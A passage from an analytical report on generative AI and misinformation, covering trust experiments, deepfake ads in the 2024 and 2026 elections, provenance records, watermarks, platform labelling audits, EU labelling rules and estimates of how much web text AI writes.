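A single false denial does not seem to damage trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found that denials had no effect on trust compared with silence, whether the evidence was written or on video. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a misinformation claim than after an apology, but this may only mean that an apology raises trust by confirming what journalists reported. Grohmann and colleagues found no difference in trust between people who read the false denial and people who read the apology. Participants who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but people who already distrust the media may be quicker to suspect a fake. These surveys tested only a single denial, so they don't measure the effect of years of denials.

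Surveys show general unease. heise online's *Studie* (2026) presents German research from October 2026 under the headline that AI videos are massively undermining trust in moving images, and adds that most Germans fall for deepfakes and want strict labelling rules. medianet's *Digital Fairness als Aufgabe der Branche* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 1,000 people in Austria, in which 80% doubted that most people can reliably recognise fake news and AI-generated news texts, and only 15% said they trusted such AI texts. The 15% figure doesn't necessarily show distrust of news in general, since distrust of AI-generated texts could equally well send readers back to human journalists.

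More than half of the Swiss population regard journalistic media as a source of disinformation, according to *Jahrbuch Qualität der Medien*, an interview with the media researcher Daniel Vogler on the trade site persoenlich.com. This is outright distrust of news, but a survey cannot show how much of it AI has caused. Trust was already low in some countries before convincing video generators were widely available. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues from 2021 and 2022, only 23% to 33% of American participants who had seen no false denial said they trusted the media.

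An experiment can isolate the effect of AI more directly. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, to test what happens when readers discover how hard it is to recognise generated images. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, about 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz after seeing an email or a pop-up on the newspaper's website.

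Each reader was randomly assigned one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was AI-generated. The other showed real pictures and asked readers to name the country where each was taken. Readers got 88.4% of the geography questions right but only 28% of the AI questions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers.

The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It reduced trust in each of six outlets and platforms, from the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF to TikTok, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, and reduced an index combining all six by about 0.1. Readers' trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also fell, but only by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

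Yet the same readers used the newspaper more. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits to its pages than those who had taken the geography quiz. From the sixth day on, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, retention was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, or about a third fewer cancellations. That is a difference of around 35 subscribers among the roughly 3,000 in that group whose accounts the researchers could track. They estimate the extra retention to be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

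Campante and colleagues explain the combination of lower trust and higher use by scarcity. When trustworthiness becomes scarce, Campante says in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, it "becomes very valuable". Their model assumes that readers want accurate information, so demand for an outlet falls as the variance of its reports around the truth rises. AI fakes add an amount Δ to the variance of every source, but an outlet that checks its material can limit the increase to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with 2, and fakes add 2. If the newspaper's α is 0.25, its variance rises to 1.5, while the feed's rises to 4. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less than before, but it becomes more attractive relative to the feed, whose variance has gone from twice the newspaper's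 to almost three times. If the newspaper checked nothing, its variance would rise to 3 and it would lose much of its advantage.

Some evidence counts against the possibility that readers simply enjoyed the AI quiz more and so thought better of the newspaper. The researchers got similar results when they excluded visits to survey pages and when they used readers who had taken no quiz as the comparison group. The AI group also didn't click on more articles about AI. They mainly read more about politics and economics, which is more consistent with looking for reliable information than with looking for entertainment, although the increase was statistically significant only in some groups of readers.

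The result may not extend far beyond this newspaper's audience. Nearly all the participants already paid for a newspaper they trusted, and the increase in visits came almost entirely from heavy readers. The change in attitudes may also be temporary. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six outlets and platforms. A larger trial, registered as Campante and colleagues' *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), involves about 150,000 subscribers, a third of whom received access to an article about spotting AI videos. The researchers assign people from the mailing list, so the trial can measure the offer's effect on subscribers in general, including the many who would never take a quiz.

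### Is lower trust a harm or a sensible adjustment?

Some loss of trust is justified. If convincing false videos have become common enough to support the 0.3 in the bribery example, a viewer is right to be only 75% sure rather than 99%. Vogler similarly argues that distrust is part of media literacy, and does not see Swiss attitudes to journalism only as a warning sign.

But viewers can lose something even when they are right to be more cautious. A viewer who is correctly only 75% confident that a recording is real knows less than one who could once have been 99% confident, and this harms people who need others to believe them. Someone who films a police beating may have one recording and no other witness. Even if viewers' doubts about it are reasonable, the officer might go free as a result. Fact-checkers, courts and newspapers can look for corroboration, but that takes time and money that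 one good recording used to save.

People can also adjust too far. Suppose the true chance of a false bribery video were 0.02. Belief should then reach 98%, and viewers who assumed 0.3 would be 23 points too sceptical. There is some reason to suspect that people make this kind of error. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of AI literacy, notes that people encounter misinformation online less often than many assume, yet public concern about it is relatively high, and warns that generative AI may widen this gap. However, the study covers misinformation generally, and the frequency of false news stories does not determine how often a false video of a given event would appear.

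Doubting one's own ability to spot fakes is probably more useful than doubting everyone's honesty. Medienanstalt NRW's *Newsletter Informationsintermediaere Vol. 16* summarises research in which people who learned that they had seen a deepfake lost confidence in their ability to detect one. That loss of confidence seems reasonable given how poorly viewers perform, but it becomes harmful if they conclude that no source can do better.

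How people respond to doubt depends on whether they have a source they consider reliable. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers went back to the newspaper they trusted after failing a quiz. Many of the Swiss who see journalism as a source of disinformation may not have such a source. In Sudan, Mohamed found little trust in the media, and people often accused fact-checkers of bias when a verdict went against their side. Telling people there that AI can fake anything might only give them another reason to believe their own faction.

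## Has generated content changed elections or public crises?

Reviews of the 2024 elections found that generated content had much smaller effects than predicted. Many observers had expected it to change the course of elections. In the American midterms of November 2026, the party that bought most of the AI ads lost heavily. Neither result rules out an effect, because nobody can see how the same people would have voted without such content.

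### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was amplifying distorted information that could destabilise societies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. The same month, American voters received a robocall in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice. A New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine.

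The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two major false stories in the last weeks of the presidential campaign were that immigrants were eating pets and that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, was mishandling relief after two hurricanes. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either story.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who conducted the study of 78 deepfakes, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world, compiled in 2024. For each case, they identified the purpose of the AI and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* quotes their main findings that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

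A political deepfake can be openly artificial. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to make a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorses its candidates (NPR, 2024). Viewers who knew he was dead were unlikely to mistake it for a new recording. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon won the presidency, but that does not show that the video helped him.

Databases like WIRED's contain only the cases that somebody noticed, so they miss any fake good enough to escape exposure. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* reports that its own collection and three others each had fewer than 100 examples, while a broader one at Purdue University had just under 500, going back to 2017. Counting cases also gives a clip with a hundred viewers the same weight as one with a million. Kapoor and Narayanan's study is therefore good evidence about how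 known campaigns used AI, but not about how many votes it changed.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI in 2024. This is strong evidence against the predicted upheaval, but weaker evidence against a small effect in a close race. Daniel Schiff, a researcher on the liar's dividend experiments, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed effective at stirring up partisan hostility and cementing false impressions of candidates.

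### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 campaigns. It published its running count for 2026 in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) in September, and an October release described in Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

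| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total, which it credited to the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads in that count. In Wesleyan's October sample, Republicans accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending.

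These sums are what campaigns paid to show the ads, and they do not measure deception. Wesleyan counts any ad that AI generated or enhanced. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that this can mean a generated handshake in place of stock footage or a generated likeness of a candidate. Without AI, the campaigns would presumably have spent much of this money on conventional ads.

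The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for generated visuals. It says its total is certainly too low, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer and many uses of AI are hard to spot. The method probably also makes disclosure look more common than it was, because labelled ads are easier to find. The fall in disclosure from 48% to 27% does not prove that campaigns became more secretive, because the team may have found the labelled ads first and become better at spotting the others.

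The Texas Senate race between Democrat James Talarico and Republican Ken Paxton produced some of the most realistic examples. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm in which a generated Talarico calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat and adds, "So true." In June a group aligned with President Trump announced a six-figure airtime purchase for an ad in which a generated Talarico wears a dress and sings in praise of gender transitions for minors.

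Paxton's own ad showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that the monologue combined real remarks, changed some wording and sometimes removed context. So even viewers who recognised the footage as generated would not have known which words were Talarico's.

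Talarico beat Paxton in the midterms. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates and that Republicans suffered heavy losses at every level. These results would be surprising if AI ads had the power that people feared in 2024, but they are weak evidence that the ads had no effect. Parties attack the opponents they fear most, so strong candidates tend to attract more deepfakes. Republicans also bought most of the AI ads, and they may have done badly that year for unrelated reasons. An ad that moved 1% of voters from Talarico to Paxton would have cut Talarico's lead by two percentage points, and Paxton could still have lost.

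A better test would randomly assign areas to receive an AI-generated ad, a conventional ad with the same message, or neither. Researchers could then separate the effect of using AI from the effect of political advertising in general.

Using AI in ads could also lose a candidate votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that when the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, viewers trusted the content less and were less receptive to the message. In another of the foundation's surveys, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. However, the experiment tested the effect of disclaimers, and most of the ads in Wesleyan's sample had none. People who see a public figure doing something bad may also keep their negative feelings even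 if they know the footage is synthetic, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios.

Some harms would not show up in election results. Talarico responded to Paxton's ad by saying that it contained lies about him and that he had tried to ban such deepfakes through legislation. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less time presenting their own platforms.

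### Are the fears overblown?

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), the best-known case against alarm, predates all of these elections. It argued that fears of generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were overblown, because demand limits how far misinformation spreads, cheap fakes already served the purpose, and most people see little misinformation anyway. The 2024 elections largely fit this argument. Realistic video has since become cheap and widely available, which affects some parts of the argument more than others.

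The point about demand has held up best. If someone who enjoys conspiracy theories has time for twenty false posts a day and can already find thousands, a million more will hardly change what they believe. The pet-eating story and the rumour of Hemedti's death in Sudan both spread because people wanted to believe them, and neither needed a convincing fake. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) likewise finds that whether political content resonates or reaches many people depends heavily on its social context.

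Demand matters less when people do not choose what they see. A campaign that buys television time can show a deepfake to voters who would never have looked for one, although it could always do the same with a misleading conventional ad. Demand can also rise suddenly. In the first hours after a flood or an air strike, many people want to see what happened, but there may be little genuine footage. A forger can then generate a fake video faster than they could find old footage that fits.

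This also weakens the claim that cheap fakes were already good enough. The claim holds for the Biden call, which a skilled impressionist could have recorded, and perhaps for Paxton's ad. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's quotes on their own. But a fact-checker can expose old footage with a false caption by finding the original, and a wholly generated clip has no original to find. Some clips in the crisis-video experiment fooled all five reviewers, so a forger no longer has to settle for an obvious fake or for old footage that doesn't match the event well.

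*Generative Propaganda* also disputes that cost and quality limited deepfakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their AI use obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, because they wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is right, campaigns would become bolder once they expected less punishment, even with the same technology.

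PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared how the media and the public would react. By June 2026 that attitude seemed to be changing. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, described the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery as a "really normalizing force". The surge in spending fits her explanation, but generators also improved greatly between the two elections, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether normalization or better tools mattered more.

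How much misinformation people see depends on where they live and what they watch. The 112 items in Full Fact's British sample drew tens of millions of views over fifteen months. Even 70 million views would be only about one per resident, and some people would have seen many of the items and others none. Total exposure must have been higher, since the sample was not exhaustive. In the United States, AI ads backed by more than $100 million ran in 34 states, so it is harder to argue that most voters there saw little AI-made political content, though much of it may not have been false.

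On personalisation, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises two of the 2023 paper's arguments: generative AI does little to improve the systems that deliver targeted messages, and targeting has limited effects because most recipients pay no attention. The point about attention is more convincing for ads than for chatbots. In the trivia experiment, the participants whom an AI system persuaded had to pay attention to talk to it. But the researchers had recruited those participants, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to start a conversation.

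### Potential harm in public crises

Full Fact attempted a broader assessment of harm in its October 2026 analysis. The charity chose examples of different types, including generated videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. Its analysts then judged the risk of harm using a model developed in a four-year research project.

They concluded that 94 of the 112 items (83.9%) created a substantively false or misleading understanding, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They thought 46 items (41.1%) could have specific consequences, including serious unrest, vigilante violence, financial scams, damage to health and changes in attitudes to climate policy.

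The sample contained only misinformation, so the 83.9% is not the share of all AI content that misleads people. The 41.1% also depends on which items the analysts included. If 46 dangerous fakes had circulated in Britain, a researcher who collected them along with 66 trivial ones would classify 41.1% of the sample as potentially harmful. With 9,954 trivial ones instead of 66, the share would be less than 0.5%, although the danger to the public would be the same.

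A potential for harm also does not mean that harm occurred. For a fake to contribute to a riot, people must see it and act differently because of it. If an ordinary rumour would have drawn the same crowd, the fake made no difference, however many people saw it. Full Fact judged that 39 of the possible outcomes could affect a large part of society or all of it. Some of these would be among the hardest to confirm, because they involve gradual changes in attitude after repeated exposure to similar claims, whereas a scam leaves a victim and a payment to trace.

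The generated clip from the Nepal floods of August 2026 is a small example of the difficulty. Someone who believed it would have been wrong about one village street but right that Nepal was flooding. The clip could still have done serious harm by, for instance, sending rescuers or worried relatives to the wrong place, but only they could provide evidence of that.

False claims about whether help is coming may be more dangerous, because people in a disaster act on them. The falsehoods about FEMA after Hurricanes Helene and Milton were of this kind, and according to Schneier, AI did not drive them. To show that a generated video had made such a rumour worse, researchers would need to find that it spread further, convinced more people or led more people to refuse help than the same rumour in plain text.

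## Do labels, provenance records and media training help?

Neither viewers nor detectors can reliably identify fakes made by the newest generators, so companies and lawmakers have turned to disclosure. The maker of a file attaches information about its origin, and a platform shows that information to viewers as a label. The label often does not appear. When it does, people tend to trust the item less, even if the item is accurate.

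### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes a manifest, a list of statements such as the time, the device and the fact that a camera took the picture. The manifest also contains a hash, a short string of characters computed from the image that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image. The camera then signs the manifest with a secret key. Only the holder of that key could have produced the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photo at capture, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*. A company that runs an image generator can also sign a manifest identifying an image as AI-made.

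Cropping the photograph changes its hash, so the first manifest no longer matches the file. Editing software that supports the standard adds a second manifest, which lists the crop, refers to the first manifest and has its own hash and signature. When the newspaper uploads the cropped photograph, the platform can check each signature, compare the latest hash with the file and show users a label or a full history.

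A valid provenance record proves only that a particular signer vouched for its statements and that nobody has changed the file since. If someone uses a camera that signs its photos to photograph a screen playing a generated video, the record will correctly identify the result as a real photograph, even though the scene on the screen was generated.

A provenance record reaches viewers only if everyone who handles the file takes part. A forger can use an open generator that doesn't sign its output, and many platforms and messaging apps discard metadata when they compress an upload. A screenshot also loses the record. Nearly every genuine photograph ever taken lacks a record too, so a missing one is very weak evidence that an image is fake. Even when the record is intact, viewers may not see it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the standard, told Indicator, a publication that investigates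 digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Companies also write and read the data in incompatible ways. In a March 2026 comparison by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, OpenAI and Google put their AI declarations inside C2PA manifests, while Meta AI used an older field in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn seemed to read only C2PA and Instagram only the older field. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. An image from Meta AI could therefore be labelled on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, even with its metadata intact.

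### Watermarks in the content itself

A watermark is a signal within the pixels, sound or words, so it can survive a screenshot or compression that would delete a manifest. In an image, the generator makes small changes that people cannot see but software can detect. In text, it slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule. Suppose a simple rule favours half the available words at each step. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that, which would rarely happen by chance.

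Text watermarking works badly when there is only one natural way to write something, as in a quotation or a sum, and rewriting the text weakens the signal. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) acknowledges both limits but rates the loss in writing quality as negligible to small. Google deployed text watermarking in 2024, and Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text in August 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

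A watermark usually contains much less information than a manifest, and checking it requires a detector, which the generator's owner often controls. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six and fooled all but one. Shared watermarks would leave people with fewer detectors to try. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners on its SynthID watermark. The two methods can support each other, since a watermark can point to a stored copy of a manifest after a platform has deleted the original, but neither helps with a generator that adds no marks.

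### How often platforms label generated posts

Indicator has twice tested the system by posting AI-generated images and videos and counting how many were labelled. In October 2025, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube labelled only 169 of 516 posts. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. The system worked when both the AI tool and the platform supported it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, for example, labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools.

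These were easy cases, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark them. A person who wants to deceive can choose another tool. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it measured in circulation. Some labels are also easy to miss. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that creators' disclosures on TikTok were often buried in long lists of hashtags.

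Disclosure looks even worse in advertising. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, checked Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. It flagged 3,379 files, one in eleven, as containing AI media, and only two carried a disclosure, as Rijo reported in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (2026). If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the files without AI media, about half of the flags would be false, but still only about one in a thousand of the files that did contain AI media would have carried a disclosure. Some of the ads may not have needed one, since Resemble judged that only 70% of the AI media was made to look real.

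YouTube now labels generated videos automatically but does not recommend them less, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Meta announced a tougher policy on 2 December 2026. Creators must label realistic generated content, and Meta will limit the reach of posts that lack a label (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). This gives creators a reason to disclose, but only if Meta can find those who don't. If a detector mistakes a real video for a fake, the video's creator loses viewers until a review corrects the mistake.

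### What labels do to belief

People rate the same work lower when they think AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when the label attributed them to AI. AI labels can also reduce trust in human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it, but only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

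Results for factual text are less uniform, with some experiments finding that a label lowers perceived accuracy or quality and others finding no clear effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that unrepresentative volunteer samples may explain some of the disagreement. It used a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article with an AI label and half the same article without it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

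It is reasonable to trust AI content less if it tends to be less accurate. But a label gives only an item's origin, so it provides the same reason to doubt a correct AI summary as an invented one, and no reason to doubt an old photograph with a false caption. A label's wording also affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which participants understood "AI Generated" as describing how something was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

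### Can partial labelling be worse than none?

When only some items have a credibility warning, people find the others more believable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and in one experiment it persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. AI labels could have a similar effect, because a viewer who knows that a platform labels AI videos may assume that an unlabelled one is real. The size of the effect may differ, since the warnings in that research were about disputed claims.

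Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how many fakes the platform labels. The DF26 volunteers accepted 47.4% of synthetic clips when there were no labels. Suppose viewers on the platform would do the same, and that a label always stops them from believing a fake. The table shows how believable the unlabelled fakes would have to become for labelling only some fakes to deceive viewers as often as labelling none.

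| Share of fakes labelled | Fakes left unlabelled, per 100 | Acceptance rate that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (LinkedIn, Pinterest) | 33 | none: even 100% is not enough |
| 33% (TikTok) | 67 | 71% |
| 14% (Instagram) | 86 | 55% |

So the argument against partial labelling fails for a platform that labels most fakes, but it is serious at Instagram's labelling rate, where a rise of eight points would cancel the benefit. The calculation favours labelling because it treats all fakes as equally harmful, although unlabelled fakes are more likely to come from people trying to deceive.

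It also leaves out a benefit, which is that genuine clips without labels become more believable too. The DF26 volunteers had wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. In a feed of 900 real clips and 100 fakes, an eight-point rise in belief at Instagram's labelling rate would lead viewers to accept 72 more real clips and about seven more unlabelled fakes. That could still do more harm than good if one of the seven were a false evacuation order. A missing label is also only weak evidence that a clip is real. If 10% of clips are fake and a platform labels a third of those, an unlabelled clip still has a 7% chance of being fake.

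### Do warnings and training sharpen judgement?

Schools, broadcasters and governments can try to teach people to judge content for themselves, instead of marking individual items. *Echoes of Doubt*, from the University of Amsterdam, tested a short warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and Midjourney to fabricate a news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. A control group watched nothing. All three groups then judged whether the events in eight illustrated headlines had happened. Four were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated.

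The warning did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Their ability to do so, measured by d′ (where zero means no ability), averaged only 0.15 across the whole sample and did not differ reliably between groups. The odds of calling a headline fake were 1.16 times as high after the disinformation video as in the control group. If the control group called 52% of headlines fake, for example, people who watched the video would call about 56% fake. The increase was similar for true and false headlines. Many viewers wrote that the video scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

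The evidence that the video made people more suspicious is weaker than the evidence that it failed to make them more accurate. The regression behind the 1.16 seems to treat each person's eight answers as independent, although a suspicious person is likely to be suspicious several times. That makes chance differences look more significant than they are. In the researchers' other analysis, which gave each person one suspicion score, the three groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.117). The art video's effect was also too close to the disinformation video's to show that the warning mattered more than simply seeing what AI can do.

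The video gave no advice on how to check a story, so it tested warnings rather than training. Some earlier studies cited in *Echoes of Doubt* did find that people became better at telling true news from false, because their belief in false items fell further than their belief in true ones. But when only one item in twenty is false, even training with this effect can cause more errors than it prevents.

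Training people to recognise AI writing has had modest results. In one study cited by Dibia, it raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, to only about 55%. In another, people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy, which suggests that long experience may be more effective than a short course. Some researchers now try to increase trust in reliable news instead. A meta-analysis gives this approach some support, as it found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

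### Which labelling laws are in force?

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission explains that providers of generative systems must mark output in a form that machines can detect, while deployers, meaning those who use such systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

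The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the marking duty until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, but gave deployers no extension. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the duty now applies to old and new systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, which had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. The list does not include xAI, ByteDance or Kuaishou, which make Grok Imagine, Seedance and Kling, three of the video generators in the tests described earlier. The law still applies to these companies in Europe, so they must show that their own methods are adequate.

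Article 50 does not directly require social media platforms to display the marks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) argues that platforms nonetheless have significant legal responsibility, because marks are easy to remove after generation. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms must check uploads for them. California's AI Transparency Act has applied to large generative AI providers since August 2026, and its duties for large platforms are due to start in January 2027. India and New York require labels on some advertisements, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

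There is little evidence of compliance. Signing the European code shows only an intention to comply, and *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 requires neither independent audits of the marks nor a common test for them. Indicator's two audits of platform labels predate the European duties. The Resemble count, published in October 2026, found almost no disclosure, although rules in the EU and New York already covered some ads by then. China's internet regulator took its first public action over missing labels in April 2026, according to Billo, about seven months after the rules took effect.

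## How much online content is generated, who makes it, and who sees it?

Platforms and publishers leave most generated content unlabeled, so researchers estimate the total by running text detectors on large samples of web pages. The best current estimate is that about a quarter of the pages an automated program could collect from the open web in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Most of the growth has come from sites that few others link to, so readers probably see less of this text than that share suggests, though it still reaches them through search results and chatbot answers.

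### From flagged pages to an estimate

AI text detectors work in two main ways. Some, such as Pangram, are language models trained further on labelled human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Others, such as Binoculars, need no labelled examples. Binoculars measures how well one language model predicts each word of a text, then uses a second model to adjust for how predictable such a text would be anyway. Text that is unusually easy to predict is more likely to be AI-generated.

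Both kinds make mistakes, so the share of pages a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. The flags include generated pages that the detector catches and human pages that it wrongly accuses. If p is the true share of generated pages, Se the detector's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, the flagged share q is

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

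The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of AI-generated pages from the share a detector flags, given the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages and has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of generated pages. If its specificity is 99%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, the true share is about 10%. If its specificity is 95%, the true share is only about 6%, because nearly half the flags fall on human-written pages. Lower sensitivity raises the estimate, because the detector misses more generated pages. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 60%, the same 10% of flags would imply a true share of about 15%.

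A detector's error rates are hard to establish because those measured on test data may not hold on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set the free version of the detector Pangram to flag 1% of the human-written English texts in a test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when very few could have come from a language model. It flagged 4.5% of the pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them more than the prose did. The detector also missed many generated texts, catching 72% of those in one English collection but only 36% in a collection covering eight other languages.

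Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct a total, but they cannot tell which flags are wrong. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a detector's average accuracy cannot show whether that is true.

### All pages and new pages

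Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the open web roughly once a month. They estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

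The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. The model assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, after 2021. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, because a rise in flagged pages can come from either more generated pages or more false positives. Binoculars, the second detector, was also nearly uninformative on ordinary web pages, so the result depends heavily on Pangram. "About a quarter" is a reasonable summary, but the estimate is not precise to a decimal place.

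Three other measurements give quite different numbers. For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the free version of Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them. The search-marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles with publication dates.

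| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
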